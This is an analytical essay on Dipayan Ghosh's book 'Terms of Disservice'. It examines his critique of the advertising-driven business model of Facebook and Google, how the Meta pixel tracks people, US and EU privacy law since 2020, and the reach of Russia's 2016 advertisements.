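# Dipayan Ghosh's "Terms of Disservice": its account of Silicon Valley's business model and its proposals

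## The book, its central argument and its reception

*Terms of Disservice: How Silicon Valley Is Destructive by Design*, by Dipayan Ghosh, is about how the largest American internet companies make money and how this affects public life. Ghosh is a computer scientist who advised the Obama White House and then worked on privacy policy at Facebook. He traces online disinformation, hate speech and discrimination to a single business model, in which a company builds a service that holds people's attention, records what they do there, and uses algorithms to choose the posts and advertisements each person sees. He proposes rules on privacy, transparency and competition, which he calls a digital social contract. Brookings Institution Press, part of a Washington think tank, released the book on 16 June 2020, four months before the US Justice Department sued Google under antitrust law.

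### The author and the origin of his programme

Ghosh came to the subject as an engineer with an interest in economics. His doctoral thesis at Cornell examined the economic conditions under which companies and consumers would adopt strong privacy standards, according to UConn's *Dipayan P. Ghosh*, a biography at the University of Connecticut, where he took his first degree. He worked at the White House on what big data meant for consumer privacy, then moved to Facebook's Washington office. The publisher's blurb reverses the order of these jobs, but UConn's *Dipayan Ghosh*, a conference biography from soon after he joined Facebook, lists the White House as a past post. He wrote the book after leaving Facebook, the company he criticises most. Its opening chapter draws on press reports, congressional testimony and published company figures rather than leaked documents.

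After Facebook, Ghosh went to the think tank New America and the Harvard Kennedy School. Undated profiles, including Tech Policy Press' *Dipayan Ghosh*, list him as co-director of Harvard's Digital Platforms & Democracy Project. The latest dated work on his Federation of American Scientists page, *Dipayan Ghosh*, is a June 2021 memo on AI regulation. His current public role is unclear.

The book's programme was nearly two years old when the book came out. Ghosh had worked it out with Ben Scott, a former State Department adviser, in two reports on disinformation. In the first, from January 2018, they argued that the central problem was neither Russian spies nor any one social media platform, as APO's *Dipayan Ghosh*, a listing in an Australian policy archive, summarises it. The second contains the reforms. Ghosh and Scott (2018), in *Digital Deceit II*, called for a "digital social contract"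 on three principles:

- Transparency: citizens have a right to know who is trying to influence their political views, and how.
- Privacy: individuals should have more control over how companies collect, use and profit from their data.
- Competition: consumers should have real alternatives for finding, sending and receiving information.

They put most of what Ghosh would later propose under these headings, including public archives of political advertisements, stricter merger control and the right to move one's data to a rival service. They thought the plan needed every part to succeed.

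The book blames the business model more than the report did. Ghosh and Scott wrote in the report that digital platforms "did not cause the fractured and irrational politics" of modern societies, but argued that the economics of digital markets made existing divisions worse. By 2020 Ghosh had added to the list of harms and held the business model "chiefly responsible" for damage to democracies around the world. But elsewhere in the same chapter he holds it responsible only "in part", and the report's wording is easier to defend.

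*Terms of Disservice* has five chapters and a foreword by John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. Ghosh sets out his argument in the first chapter, "The Business Model". The next three cover data ("The Harvesting of All Knowledge"), algorithms ("The Commercialization of Bias") and platform growth ("Capitalism Consuming the World"). He presents his reforms in the last, "A New Social Contract", and argues for radical reform in a four-page coda. Ghosh, a privacy specialist, devotes 62 pages to data and 36 each to algorithms and growth.

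### Which companies make up the consumer internet

Ghosh (2020), in *The Business Model*, begins with the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's account of how scientists keep a shared framework, or paradigm, until contrary observations force them to abandon it. The paradigm Ghosh wants to overturn is the public's habit of crediting Facebook, Google and Amazon with the virtues of the internet. He shares the credit for challenging it with earlier critics, including the investor Roger McNamee, the former Google designer Tristan Harris and the Harvard scholar Shoshana Zuboff. When he adds that few people have implicated the business model, he understates the contribution of Zuboff, whose theory of "surveillance capitalism" is about that model. His own contribution is more practical. He tries to identify which companies run the model, explain how its parts reinforce one another, and propose a rule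 to address each part.

He begins with a table of the biggest American internet companies by revenue, and then strikes most of them out.

| Companies | Revenue, US$ billion (2016–2018) | Place in the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Facebook, Twitter | 120.8; 55.01; 2.44 | The core |
| Amazon | 253.9 | Increasingly in, through its advertising business |
| Netflix, Booking, eBay, Expedia, Uber, Groupon, Airbnb | 15.8; 12.7; 10.75; 10.1; 7.5; 2.8; 1.7 | Out: too little exchange with each user |
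| Salesforce, Workday | 10.5; 1.56 | Out: their customers are mainly businesses |

Ghosh leaves Apple out of the table because it earns its money mainly from devices and the software tied to them. He also leaves out Microsoft because it sells software. Microsoft runs the Bing search engine, but he reasons that Bing brings in too little of its revenue to have much influence on how the company behaves. Salesforce operates over the internet, but it deals with businesses and has little contact with individual users. Uber and Expedia do deal with individuals, and may set cookies (small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser) to guess where someone lives and how much they might spend. But they have far less material with which to hold a person's attention, and Expedia would damage its main business if it tried to imitate Facebook.

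Ghosh uses "the consumer internet" to mean the few firms that profit from a continuous exchange with individual users: Facebook (whose parent company is now Meta), Google and Twitter (now X), with Pinterest and Snapchat in a second rank. He calls these firms "dialogical" because they record how each user scrolls, hovers, clicks and replies, and change what the user sees next accordingly. Amazon is a harder case, since most of its revenue comes from elsewhere, but Ghosh includes it because of its advertising. He reproduces a February 2019 forecast by the research firm eMarketer for that year's US digital advertising market, which it put at $129.34 billion. eMarketer expected Google to take 37.2% and Facebook 22.1%, about 59% together, and Amazon's share to rise to 8.8% from 6.8% the year before.

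The table groups Netflix with Uber and Airbnb, but Ghosh does not argue separately for including it. His reason for the group fits Netflix badly, since Netflix records what each subscriber watches and arranges its catalogue accordingly. A better reason would have been that in 2020 Netflix sold subscriptions and no advertising, and its viewers could not post anything for other viewers to see. Ghosh himself says that posting is what links Facebook, Google and Twitter, which is true of Google's YouTube but much less true of its search engine.

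A more serious difficulty is that Ghosh leaves some companies out partly because they did not inflict harms such as disinformation. If he selects companies partly for the harm they do, the fact that they share a business model cannot establish that the model causes the harm. To test that, one would want to look at companies that do harm without using the model, or at companies that use it and do little harm.

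Ghosh expects people to dispute his groupings and suggests testing them against what each company's leaders ask governments to do. He argues that chief executives speak for their shareholders, so calls to restrict the use of personal data will come from companies that do not depend on it. Tim Cook of Apple has said that making money from customers' personal data should have no place in Silicon Valley. Marc Benioff of Salesforce called Facebook "the new cigarettes". Brad Smith of Microsoft has urged governments to move faster and catch up with technology. Ghosh reads all of these statements as commercial positioning, with a motive beyond good publicity. Facebook and Google were spending their advertising profits on products that threatened the other companies, such as Workplace (against Salesforce), Google's phones (against Apple) and Google Docs (against Microsoft), so all three companies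 would benefit from rules that cut into those profits.

Ghosh spends the longest on Apple. In 2017 China required foreign companies to store Chinese citizens' data inside the country with a Chinese partner and to let the government inspect it. Within days Apple disclosed a deal for a data centre in Guizhou on those terms. Ghosh takes this as proof that Tim Cook's stand on privacy is not a matter of principle.

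This is a fair criticism of Apple, but the test is weak because one can find a selfish motive for nearly any statement after the fact. Companies inside the boundary have also come to support regulation when it suited them. Ghosh and Scott themselves noted in 2018 that public pressure had reversed the technology companies' early opposition to the Honest Ads Act, a bill on political advertising. The share of revenue that a company earns from targeted advertising would sort the companies about as well, without any guessing at motives.

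### The feedback loop

The model itself has three pillars in Ghosh's first chapter: compelling services, personal data that go into profiles, and algorithms. Each feeds the next.

The business model starts with a service people want to use, such as Facebook's news feed, Messenger, WhatsApp or Instagram. These services benefit from a network effect, meaning that each user gets more value as more people join. A new competitor would have to build both a user base and costly infrastructure from nothing. The company collects data as people use the service. On YouTube, this includes how long they watch, where they hover or tap, the time of day, and their device, location, browser and connection. The company uses this data to infer a behavioural profile, a continually updated estimate of one person's interests, beliefs and habits.

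Machine-learning systems then use the profile for content curation and ad targeting. Content curation is the choice and ordering of what each user sees in a feed or a list of recommendations, which the company tunes to keep that user engaged. Ad targeting matches an advertisement to the users most likely to respond. A feed that suits users better keeps them on the platform longer, so the company can show them more advertisements and collect more data about them. It uses that data to refine the profile, and the cycle repeats. Drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, Ghosh adds that this harms civic life, because once everyone's feed is different, no one has a clear idea of what the rest of the public is reading, as people did with broadcast television.

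Advertisers' money enters this cycle late. In *Their Understanding of Who We Are*, a long interview by Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, Ghosh explains how a sale works. A company like Nike describes the consumers it wants. Facebook finds the users who fit the description and on whom the campaign would work best, then shows them the advertisement on its own services and, through a system called Audience Network, on other companies' sites and apps. Each time the advertisement is shown counts as an impression, and each time a user follows the link counts as a click. An advertiser can also target people it already knows, such as visitors to its website (which Facebook calls a Custom Audience), and extend the campaign to strangers who seem to share their interests (a Lookalike Audience). Ghosh treats data brokers, which trade in personal records, and ad exchanges, which are automated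 markets for advertising space, as appendages of the same model.

Ghosh also insists that users give their attention and data in exchange for the service. He calls data a new currency, one he thinks national regulators have not yet learned to measure. The company combines the attention and data, sorts users into classes, and sells access to those classes to anyone who wants to influence them, whether Chanel or a presidential campaign.

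Ghosh's list of pillars varies. In Chapter 1 they are engaging services, data and algorithms, but the chapter's subtitle is "Data, Algorithms, and Platform Growth", and the fourth chapter covers growth. Speaking to Fitch, Ghosh named data collection, opaque algorithms and the maintenance of platform dominance. The two lists can be reconciled, since his discussion of engaging services turns almost at once to network effects and barriers to entry, but they lead to different remedies. Competition rules address dominance but do not obviously address a service that people find hard to put down, and rivals competing for users' time could make their products more compulsive still. Ghosh would reply that Facebook can ignore the demand for a less poisonous network only because nobody is in a position to supply one. That is plausible, though it assumes users would choose the calmer product.

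The loop explains Ghosh's impatience with common descriptions of the business. When Senator Orrin Hatch asked Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 how Facebook made money, Zuckerberg answered, "Senator, we run ads." Ghosh thinks this answer describes only the last step and leaves out everything that makes the advertising valuable: the servers, the software, the contracts with other companies, the profiling and the contest for attention. He also thinks it makes replacing advertising with subscriptions look like a simple solution, an idea he rejects.

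The other description, that the business is "all about data", is incomplete. Ghosh agrees that these companies hold more data on individuals than any company or government ever has, but firms in other industries have collected personal data for decades without earning anything like Google's margins. Those margins also depend on the algorithms that turn data into predictions and the dominance that keeps competitors from doing the same.

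### Why content moderation comes second

Ghosh regards the harms that fill the news as symptoms of a system that promotes whatever holds attention. They include hate speech, disinformation, foreign election interference, algorithmic discrimination, terrorist recruitment, incitement to violence and alleged bias against conservatives. He accepts that people are right to care about these harms. Many YouTube users find videos of shootings and bombings gripping, he writes, so a system that maximises engagement will rank those videos higher.

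*Are digital giants like Facebook destructive by design?* (2020), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, helps explain the words "by design" in the book's subtitle. It presents Ghosh as arguing that the companies' disturbing conduct is deliberate. He does mean this about their data collection, but he describes violence and falsehood as negative externalities, which are costs that a business imposes on people outside the transaction. He argues that the companies tolerate these harms as long as the law allows.

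If that is right, moderation alone cannot succeed. Ghosh told Fitch that hiring more moderators, refining detection software or setting up Facebook's Oversight Board risked "an unending game of whack-a-mole". One system would maximise profit by spreading engaging material while another tried to remove the worst of it, and he expected the company to favour the first. He still wants harmful content flagged and taken down, but thinks rules should mainly target the business itself. Datta (2021), in *How Big Tech is watching you*, a review of the book in the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*, picks out another reason for separating the two. Rules about content will vary with each country's culture, while privacy, transparency and economic regulation are a separate discussion.

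The strength of this argument depends on how much of the harm the loop causes, and in the first chapter Ghosh relies largely on testimony. Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, said that YouTube's recommendations exist to get people addicted. Chamath Palihapitiya, a former Facebook vice president, said that the company's feedback loops were destroying how society works, though he later softened some of his remarks. Both men know the products well, but their statements don't measure how much disinformation would remain if the ranking changed.

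WhatsApp is an awkward case for this argument. Ghosh counts it among Facebook's core services, and Datta names it among the platforms that people have used to win elections and inflame tensions. Yet in 2020 WhatsApp carried encrypted messages between contacts, with no ranked feed and no advertisements. False stories spread there because people forwarded them. Ghosh could answer that Facebook's pursuit of growth put so many people on one network. That answer has some merit, but it concerns the network's size and does not support the claim that curation and ad targeting are the root of the trouble.

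### Reception

The warmest praise for the book is on the publisher's page, where it serves as advertising. Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard Law School called the book a "disturbing evidence-backed portrait" of the digital economy. Cecilia Kang, a technology reporter at the *New York Times*, welcomed its attention to business models, as did Robby Mook, who managed Clinton's 2016 campaign, and Bruce Reed, a former chief of staff to Joe Biden. Victor Pickard, a media scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, praised both the diagnosis and the policies. Some of these people were close to the project. Zittrain and Mook had posts at Harvard, where Ghosh worked, and Ghosh and Scott had thanked Pickard for reviewing their 2018 report.

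Independent reviews seem to be few. The clearest is by Datta, a former editor of the magazines *Business Today* and *Businessworld*. He found the book short, easy to read and "an excellent primer" on the dangers of big technology companies and on why existing laws fail to deal with them. He recommended it to policymakers and to ordinary readers who click through terms of service. His one reservation is that Ghosh does not make governmentData collection his subject, although governments too have begun collecting large amounts of data on their citizens. The book does have this gap, since Ghosh discusses state access to personal data in the pages on Apple and China but uses it there to discredit Tim Cook. Datta does not examine the causal argument. He also complains of data collection by Apple and Netflix, which fall outside Ghosh's boundary, so even a friendly reader did not find that boundary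 obvious.

The *Columbia Journalism Review* drew more searching responses in a week of online round tables with Ghosh, held around the time of publication. CJR reported that Olivier Sylvain, a law professor at Fordham, agreed with him that regulators must act where users cannot see long-term harms. Jennifer King, then director of privacy at a Stanford law centre, compared personal data to pollution, which no one can fix by changing individual habits, and suggested that people pool their data and manage it together. Sanjukta Paul, a law professor at Wayne State, disputed his view that Facebook is a natural monopoly (a firm that can serve its market better than several could), arguing that the law had helped to create Facebook's power.

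Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and former White House deputy chief technology officer, made the sharpest point. Ghosh had attributed the lack of a federal privacy law to a "privacy paradox", in which people enjoy a free service immediately but notice the harm only much later. Felten suggested that users may be aware of the harm but, after years of data breaches, assume that anyone who wants their information can already get it, and so give it up for very little. If he is right, a legal right to refuse data collection will change few people's behaviour until they have reason to believe that refusing works.

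## The Facebook pixel and the privacy proposals

Ghosh's main example of data collection is the Facebook pixel (now the Meta Pixel), tracking code that other companies put on their own websites. He explained it to Fitch with the example of a reader who clicks on a *New York Times* article. In his account, the Times requests the latest version of the pixel from Facebook, which sends back a tiny invisible object that sits on the page. Facebook then learns, usually without the reader's knowledge, how they got to the article, where and when they read it, what it was about, what they did on the page and how long they stayed.

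### How the pixel works

Ghosh's outline is right, but he gives the Times too large a part in it. Meta's guide for web developers, *Get Started*, tells site owners to paste a few lines of code into every page they want to track. When someone opens the page, that code makes their browser download a script from Facebook. Ghani, Vekaria and Shafiq (2026) analyzed the scripts in *PixelConfig*. The first script, which is the same on every site, fetches a second one with that site's settings, and the browser then reports each event directly to Facebook's server. So the data do not pass through the Times, and Facebook plays no part in displaying the article. A company can also send Meta such records itself, through the Conversions API described in Meta's *Website Custom Audiences*, and in that case it does pass the data to Meta as Ghosh describes.

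The description of the pixel as an invisible object is also slightly out of date. Early pixels were one-by-one-pixel images, but Meta now uses an image only as a backup for browsers that do not run JavaScript.

Ghosh's list of what Facebook learns is mostly accurate. By default, the pixel sends the page's address and details of the device. Meta also lists the visitor's IP address (which gives a rough location), the page they came from, and the labels of any buttons they click. Meta does not list reading time, but a publisher can define an event that records it.

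The most valuable item is the reader's identity. If they have logged in to Facebook on the same browser, each report includes a cookie containing their Facebook user ID in plain text. Some browsers now block cookies of this kind, so since 2018 the pixel has also stored cookies under the publisher's own domain, which the blocking does not affect. If no cookie identifies the reader, Meta can estimate a match from the IP address and device, and a site can let the pixel copy an email address or phone number from a form. Meta can also receive data about people who have never joined Facebook. As The Markup's *How We Built a Meta Pixel Inspector* (2022) points out, a gambling app may send Meta a new customer's email address whether or not that customer has a Facebook account.

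In return, the Times can use Custom and Lookalike Audiences for its own advertising. According to Meta's *Custom Audiences*, a site can group its visitors by what they did there, such as opening a certain page. Once a group has 100 members, Meta can build a lookalike from it. According to Meta's *Lookalike Audiences*, the narrow version takes the 1% of people in a country who most resemble the original group, and an advertiser can widen this to 20%.

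Meta can see who visited the Times's website, at least for the visitors it manages to match. The Times gets a group it can advertise to and, at most, an approximate head count, although Ghosh told Fitch that the paper "can see exactly who visited its website". The exchange therefore favors Meta more than Ghosh described, since the publisher helps to identify its readers and gets back only the use of the list.

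He also overstates the pressure on publishers when he says they get traffic from Facebook only if they share data. Anyone can post a link to a site that has no pixel. Such a site gives up the ability to measure and target its advertisements, which is a serious loss for a newspaper that sells subscriptions. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) describes a conflict between publishers' need for trackers and their readers' privacy. But Ghani and colleagues cite measurements showing the pixel on about a quarter of websites, so most operate without it.

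The best evidence for Ghosh's worry came after the book. Ghani and colleagues examined archived copies, from 2017 to 2024, of 18,000 health websites and 10,000 of the most popular sites. On up to 98.4% of the sites with the pixel, it collected button clicks and page details automatically, largely because Meta had switched that feature on by default. On some health sites it recorded people booking medical appointments or clicking on buttons about erectile dysfunction. Meta introduced a restricted mode in 2023, but at most 34.3% of the health sites had it, and the researchers found it gave limited protection. Since September 2025 Meta has also stopped advertisers from using audiences that suggest a health condition or a person's finances. This limits how advertisers can use the data but does not by itself stop the pixel from collecting it.

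Nearly all site owners kept the default settings, even though they are organisations and often have technical staff. Ordinary users are unlikely to change defaults more often, which is a good argument for Ghosh's view that the default should be no collection.

The pixel is one of many sources of personal data. In Brookings' *A New Social Contract for Big Tech* (2020), a podcast interview, Ghosh says Google collects searches, location, purchases, activity on Android phones and in Google's apps on iPhones, and browsing on other companies' sites that carry its trackers. Ghosh and Scott had also included data brokers, which collect records from carmakers, shops and credit agencies. They had included broadband companies such as Comcast and Verizon too, which can see which sites a household visits and had bought advertising businesses. None of these businesses belongs to the consumer internet as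 Ghosh defines it, so his privacy law would reach well beyond the companies the book blames.

### Why American law misses it

Ghosh told Fitch that American privacy law developed around identity theft, and so it protects "personally identifiable information" (PII), such as names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. A record of what somebody reads and buys usually falls outside the definition. An internet company can store that record under an identifier it created and argue that it holds no PII. Ghosh adds that the biggest companies have backed bills that keep the definition narrow.

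Courts have since accepted a very similar argument. The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 restricts companies from disclosing PII that shows which videos a customer has watched. In *Solomon v. Flipps Media* (2025), a customer of a streaming service complained that the pixel had sent Facebook a record of what she watched, together with her Facebook ID. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, ruled against her. *Meta Pixels Case Dismissed by Second Circuit*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the test it applied: PII is what would let "an ordinary person" identify someone's viewing habits, and excludes what "only a sophisticated technology company" could use, although the recipient in this case, Facebook, was such a company. *Second Circuit 'Shuts the Door' on Meta Pixel VPPA Claims* (2025), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that the court then ruled the same way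 in a case against the NFL.

This illustrates Ghosh's complaint very well, although it concerns a single statute about videos, and the First Circuit in Boston has read that statute more broadly. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear a pixel case against Paramount. According to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court to Review Paramount Newsletter Meta Pixel Suit* (2026), the lower court decided the case on whether a newsletter subscriber counts as a consumer, so the justices do not have to decide what counts as PII.

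For most other data, the federal safeguard is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Ghosh and Scott pointed out that, perversely, a company that reserves the right to sell everything it knows about its users is harder to charge with deception than one that promises privacy and fails to provide it.

The other half of Ghosh's explanation is the privacy paradox, the delay between enjoying a service and noticing the harm. (Researchers more often use the phrase for the gap between how much people say they value privacy and how little they do to protect it.) But in 2018 he and Scott had offered a better explanation of the weak public demand for privacy law, which was that people care but have resigned themselves to having no control if they want the service. Felten later made a similar objection. Ghosh and Scott also cited a 2015 Pew survey in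 which 47% of Americans were not confident that they understood how companies might use their data. Those people can hardly have weighed the bargain and accepted it.

The main incident Ghosh discusses involves Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and was at the centre of a leak of Facebook data on 87 million people. According to *Who Owns Your Privacy?* (Abelson, Ledeen and colleagues, 2021), it began when about 270,000 people installed a personality quiz made by a researcher, Aleksandr Kogan, which gave the app access to their contacts. That is more than 300 people exposed for each one who took the quiz. Facebook was already under a 2011 FTC order that required outside audits of its privacy practices, but Ghosh and Scott noted that the auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, found nothing wrong in 2017.

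The episode is strong evidence that enforcement was weak. It supports the claim about the business model less, because the data left Facebook through a channel it had opened to app developers, and neither the pixel nor ad sales played any part in the leak. It also casts doubt on a remedy based on individual consent, because the people who took the quiz had agreed to install the app, and nearly everyone else whose data leaked had no say.

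### The remedy and its models

Ghosh wants a federal law that gives users complete control over what data companies collect and how they use it. A company would need a person's active agreement before collecting data, and the person could see the data, delete it and withdraw consent at any time. These rights would also cover the inferences in a behavioural profile, which Ghosh and Scott considered critical because companies base their commercial decisions on them. Otherwise, someone could delete every page visit that suggested a gambling habit, and the company could still classify them as a likely gambler.

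The proposal also includes two older principles. A company should say in advance why it wants the data (purpose specification) and use them only as the service reasonably requires (use limitation). Ghosh and Scott expected the proposal to weaken disinformation as well, since poorer data make targeting less precise.

They took most of it from existing models.

| Law or proposal | Consent | Data covered | Enforcement |
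|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act, 2015 draft | Control in proportion to risk and context; users can withdraw consent | Anything linkable to a person, including persistent identifiers | Never enacted |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), 2018 | Must be specific and freely given where a company relies on it | Broad; users can object to profiling for direct marketing | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
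| California Consumer Privacy Act, in force 2020 | Users can opt out of the sale of their data | Broad, but users can delete only data collected from them | Mainly the attorney general |
| Ghosh's proposal | Opt-in | All personal data and inferences | Better-funded agencies or, failing that, a right to sue |

The 2015 draft came from the Obama White House and the Commerce Department. Industry thought it too strict, and privacy advocates thought it too permissive. Ghosh recalled on the Brookings podcast that nobody in either party would sponsor it.

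Ghosh told Fitch that the GDPR gets privacy regulation right in theory and that its main weakness was enforcement. He and Scott had also complained about the clutter of consent notices and noted that some services, including the *Los Angeles Times* website, had stopped serving Europe rather than comply. Enforcement turned out to be a bigger problem than he suggested. The GDPR allows companies to process data on several grounds besides consent, and Meta relied on two of them in turn before it began asking Europeans to consent to targeted advertising in November 2023, five and a half years after the law took effect.

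Ghosh put California's law at "maybe one-third" of the GDPR, and on the podcast at 35%, a figure he attributed to privacy advocates but that nobody seems to have calculated. He and Scott thought the law weak partly because they mistakenly believed it borrowed its definition of personal information from the state's data-breach statute and so missed most modern data. The Act's main definition includes browsing history, unique identifiers and inferences a company draws to build a profile. The breach definition matters only when individuals sue. California had therefore closed much of the PII gap on paper by 2018. The law differs from Ghosh's proposal mainly in letting a company collect data until a Californian objects.

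### State, federal and European law since the book

Ghosh predicted in 2020 that more states would pass privacy laws, and that the industry would then lobby for a federal law that did little more than California's and stopped states from going further.

He was right about the states. Californians voted in 2020 to strengthen their privacy law, and the new provisions took effect in 2023 (*Data War*, Cambridge University Press). By the end of 2024, nineteen states had general privacy laws, most of which follow the opt-out approach. Maryland's law, in force since October 2025, is closer to what Ghosh and Scott wanted because it limits companies to collecting the data they reasonably need to provide the product a customer asked for.

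Ghosh also correctly foresaw a lobbying fight over state powers. Trade groups including the US Chamber of Commerce and TechNet campaigned for a single national standard to replace the "patchwork" of state laws. But the leading bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022, was stronger than the one Ghosh feared. It would have overridden most state laws, but it also limited data collection and gave individuals some right to sue. A House committee approved it by 53 votes to 2, but it never reached the floor, after Speaker Nancy Pelosi objected that it offered Californians less than they already had. A successor bill failed in 2024, and as of the end of 2025 the fight over state powers had kept Congress from passing any general privacy law.

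The GDPR remains the basic privacy law in Europe, but the European Commission proposed loosening it in November 2025. One change would treat coded data as personal only for a company that has reasonable means of identifying the person. Meta would find it hard to benefit, since the pixel's cookies are meant to identify people. Smaller companies that handle the same data but can't match it to people might no longer have to treat it as personal.

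### Paying to avoid advertisements

Some critics, including Roger McNamee, had suggested that Facebook replace its advertising with a subscription. Ghosh rejects this in the book's first chapter. If everyone had to pay $100 a year, he argues, most users in poorer countries would leave, and a movement like the Arab Spring could not organise there. If payment were optional, too few people would switch at $100 "or anything within that order of magnitude", and those least willing to pay might be the people whose feeds are most worrying.

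Meta has since offered something close to the optional version. In July 2023 the EU's highest court suggested that a platform could offer people who refuse data processing an alternative "if necessary for an appropriate fee". That November Meta let European users choose between accepting targeted advertising and paying €9.99 a month on the web or €12.99 on a phone (roughly €120 or €156 a year). A year later it cut the prices to €5.99 and €7.99 (about €72 and €96 a year), so the price has been both above and below Ghosh's figure. Meta's European advertising revenue kept growing through 2024, which indirectly suggests that few users paid, since growth would have been difficult if a large share of them had stopped seeing ads.

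This supports Ghosh's prediction, with two reservations. Meta set the price and had good reason to prefer that people accept the advertisements. Subscribers also still get a feed ranked by algorithm, so the offer could not have tested whether subscriptions reduce polarisation, however many people signed up.

Ghosh did not foresee that a subscription could become a way of obtaining consent. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, which applies only to the largest platforms. It found that, from March to November 2024, Meta had failed to offer an equivalent service that used less personal data, and that users therefore could not consent freely. Meta replied that the Commission was forcing it to offer an inferior service and in effect imposing a tariff on an American company. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would let Europeans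 choose, from January 2026, between fully personalised advertisements and ones based on less data, with no fee for either.

### Whether control moves power to users

Ghosh said on the podcast that once users have to opt in, they "shouldn't technically have any complaints". Many privacy advocates would disagree. A writer for the ACLU, the civil-liberties group, argues that people accept Facebook's terms because they cannot negotiate them or easily stay away. The writer adds that much of the data concerns other people, and that privacy should not become a luxury good. The legal scholar Daniel Solove, whom Ghosh and Scott thanked for reviewing their report, had argued in 2013 that nobody can manage their privacy separately with hundreds of companies, or judge what harm will come when someone later combines pieces of data. Ghosh and Scott also wrote that "notice and consent" was breaking down.

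They would reply that use limitation binds a company whatever the user has clicked. That is a fair answer, but it means that much of the protection Ghosh credits to user control comes from the limits on companies.

There is also good evidence that consent can matter when refusing is easy. In 2021 Apple began to require iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many users refused, and Meta said in early 2022 that the change would cost it about $10 billion that year. Ghosh had dismissed Apple's stand on privacy as commercial positioning. It may have been, but letting people refuse for free with one tap had a larger visible financial effect than the GDPR had by then. When Meta later charged people for refusing, few seem to have paid.

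Another objection is that privacy law may strengthen the companies Ghosh most wants to weaken. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 leading websites before and after the GDPR took effect, tracking their use of outside technology suppliers such as advertising and analytics companies. In the week after it took effect, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. The websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17% on a standard index. Google and Facebook gained relative share.

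The study is less damaging to Ghosh's argument than it first appears. Fewer suppliers were receiving people's data, which is the purpose of a privacy law. Both overall effects had also faded by the end of 2018, although the rise in concentration lasted among advertising suppliers, the group that matters most to his argument. The study also measured how many websites used each supplier, not the suppliers' profits or power over users.

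Ghosh and Scott had warned in 2018 that expensive rules could leave the dominant companies as the only ones able to comply. They suggested scaling the requirements to a company's size. The Digital Markets Act does this by applying only to the largest platforms, and the Commission used that law, rather than the GDPR, to get Meta to offer Europeans a free option with less personalised advertising.

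## The Russian advertisements of 2016 and the transparency proposals

Ghosh ends his first chapter with four advertisements that Russian operatives placed on Facebook and Instagram in 2016. The House Intelligence Committee released them as part of a set in November 2017, and Ghosh and Scott printed the same four in their 2018 report. For each advertisement, the committee gave the price, the audience the buyers chose, and the number of impressions and clicks. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those figures.

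| Advertisement | Chosen audience | Cost | Impressions | Clicks | Cost per 1,000 impressions | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, March | People who like "LGBT United" | $1.92 | 848 | 54 | $2.26 | 6.4% |
| Instagram, April | Interested in the Tea Party or Donald Trump | $297 | 108,433 | 857 | $2.74 | 0.8% |
| Instagram, August | Interested in military veterans | $53 | 17,654 | 517 | $3.00 | 2.9% |
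| Facebook, October | Interested in Christianity, Ron Paul or conservative broadcasters | $1.10 | 71 | 14 | $15.49 | 19.7% |

Together the four advertisements cost $353 and produced 127,006 impressions and 1,442 clicks, about 24 cents a click. The real cost was probably a little lower, because the ruble was weaker in 2016 than Ghosh's dollar figures assume. He also gives the prices in rubles, and his dollar figures all use a rate of about 58 rubles to the dollar, roughly the rate when the committee released the advertisements.

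So it was cheap to put a message in front of a chosen group of Americans, even for a foreigner paying in rubles. The figures don't establish much more than that. Nobody recorded how the people who saw the advertisements voted, one person may account for several impressions, and people click on things that amuse or annoy them. An image of Jesus arm-wrestling Satan over the election had the highest click rate, but it appeared only 71 times, and many more people must have seen it later in the news. The "LGBT United" advertisement went to people who already liked that page, which the Russians ran, so its high click rate is not surprising.

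Advertising was also the smaller part of the campaign. Facebook told Congress that the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation responsible, had spent about $100,000 on some 3,000 advertisements, which about 11 million Americans saw. The better-known figure, 126 million, is Facebook's estimate of how many people might have seen any of the agency's posts over two years, and most of those posts were unpaid. Ghosh and Scott blur the distinction between advertisements and unpaid posts when they write, in a passage about advertising, that the Russian messages reached 126 million Americans with "a modicum of funding". They put candidates' online advertising in the 2016 cycle at $1.4 billion, about 14,000 times the agency's $100,000.

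Paid and unpaid reach overlap, however. Ghosh points out in MediaWell's research review *Disinformation and the Business of the Consumer Internet* (2022) that on some platforms an advertisement becomes an ordinary post once somebody shares it, and the buyer pays nothing for the people it reaches after that.

### Whether the campaign changed votes

Ghosh writes that the Russians spread so much false news that it influenced many Americans to vote for Trump. The best test of this claim is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). It surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users more than once during the 2016 campaign and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds.

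One percent of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many exposures as Democrats or independents, so the posts mostly reached people who already leaned towards Trump. In the last month of the campaign, respondents' feeds contained an average of 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or vote.

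The campaign may still have had an effect. The most exposed one percent of the study's 1,496 participants was only 15 people, so the study could easily have missed an effect on that group. It also did not cover Facebook, Instagram, or the emails that Russian intelligence stole from Democrats and leaked. Trump won the three closest states he needed by a combined margin of about 78,000 votes, and no survey of this size could detect a shift that small. But Ghosh presents the effect on votes as a fact, which the study does not support.

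### The commercialization of decisions

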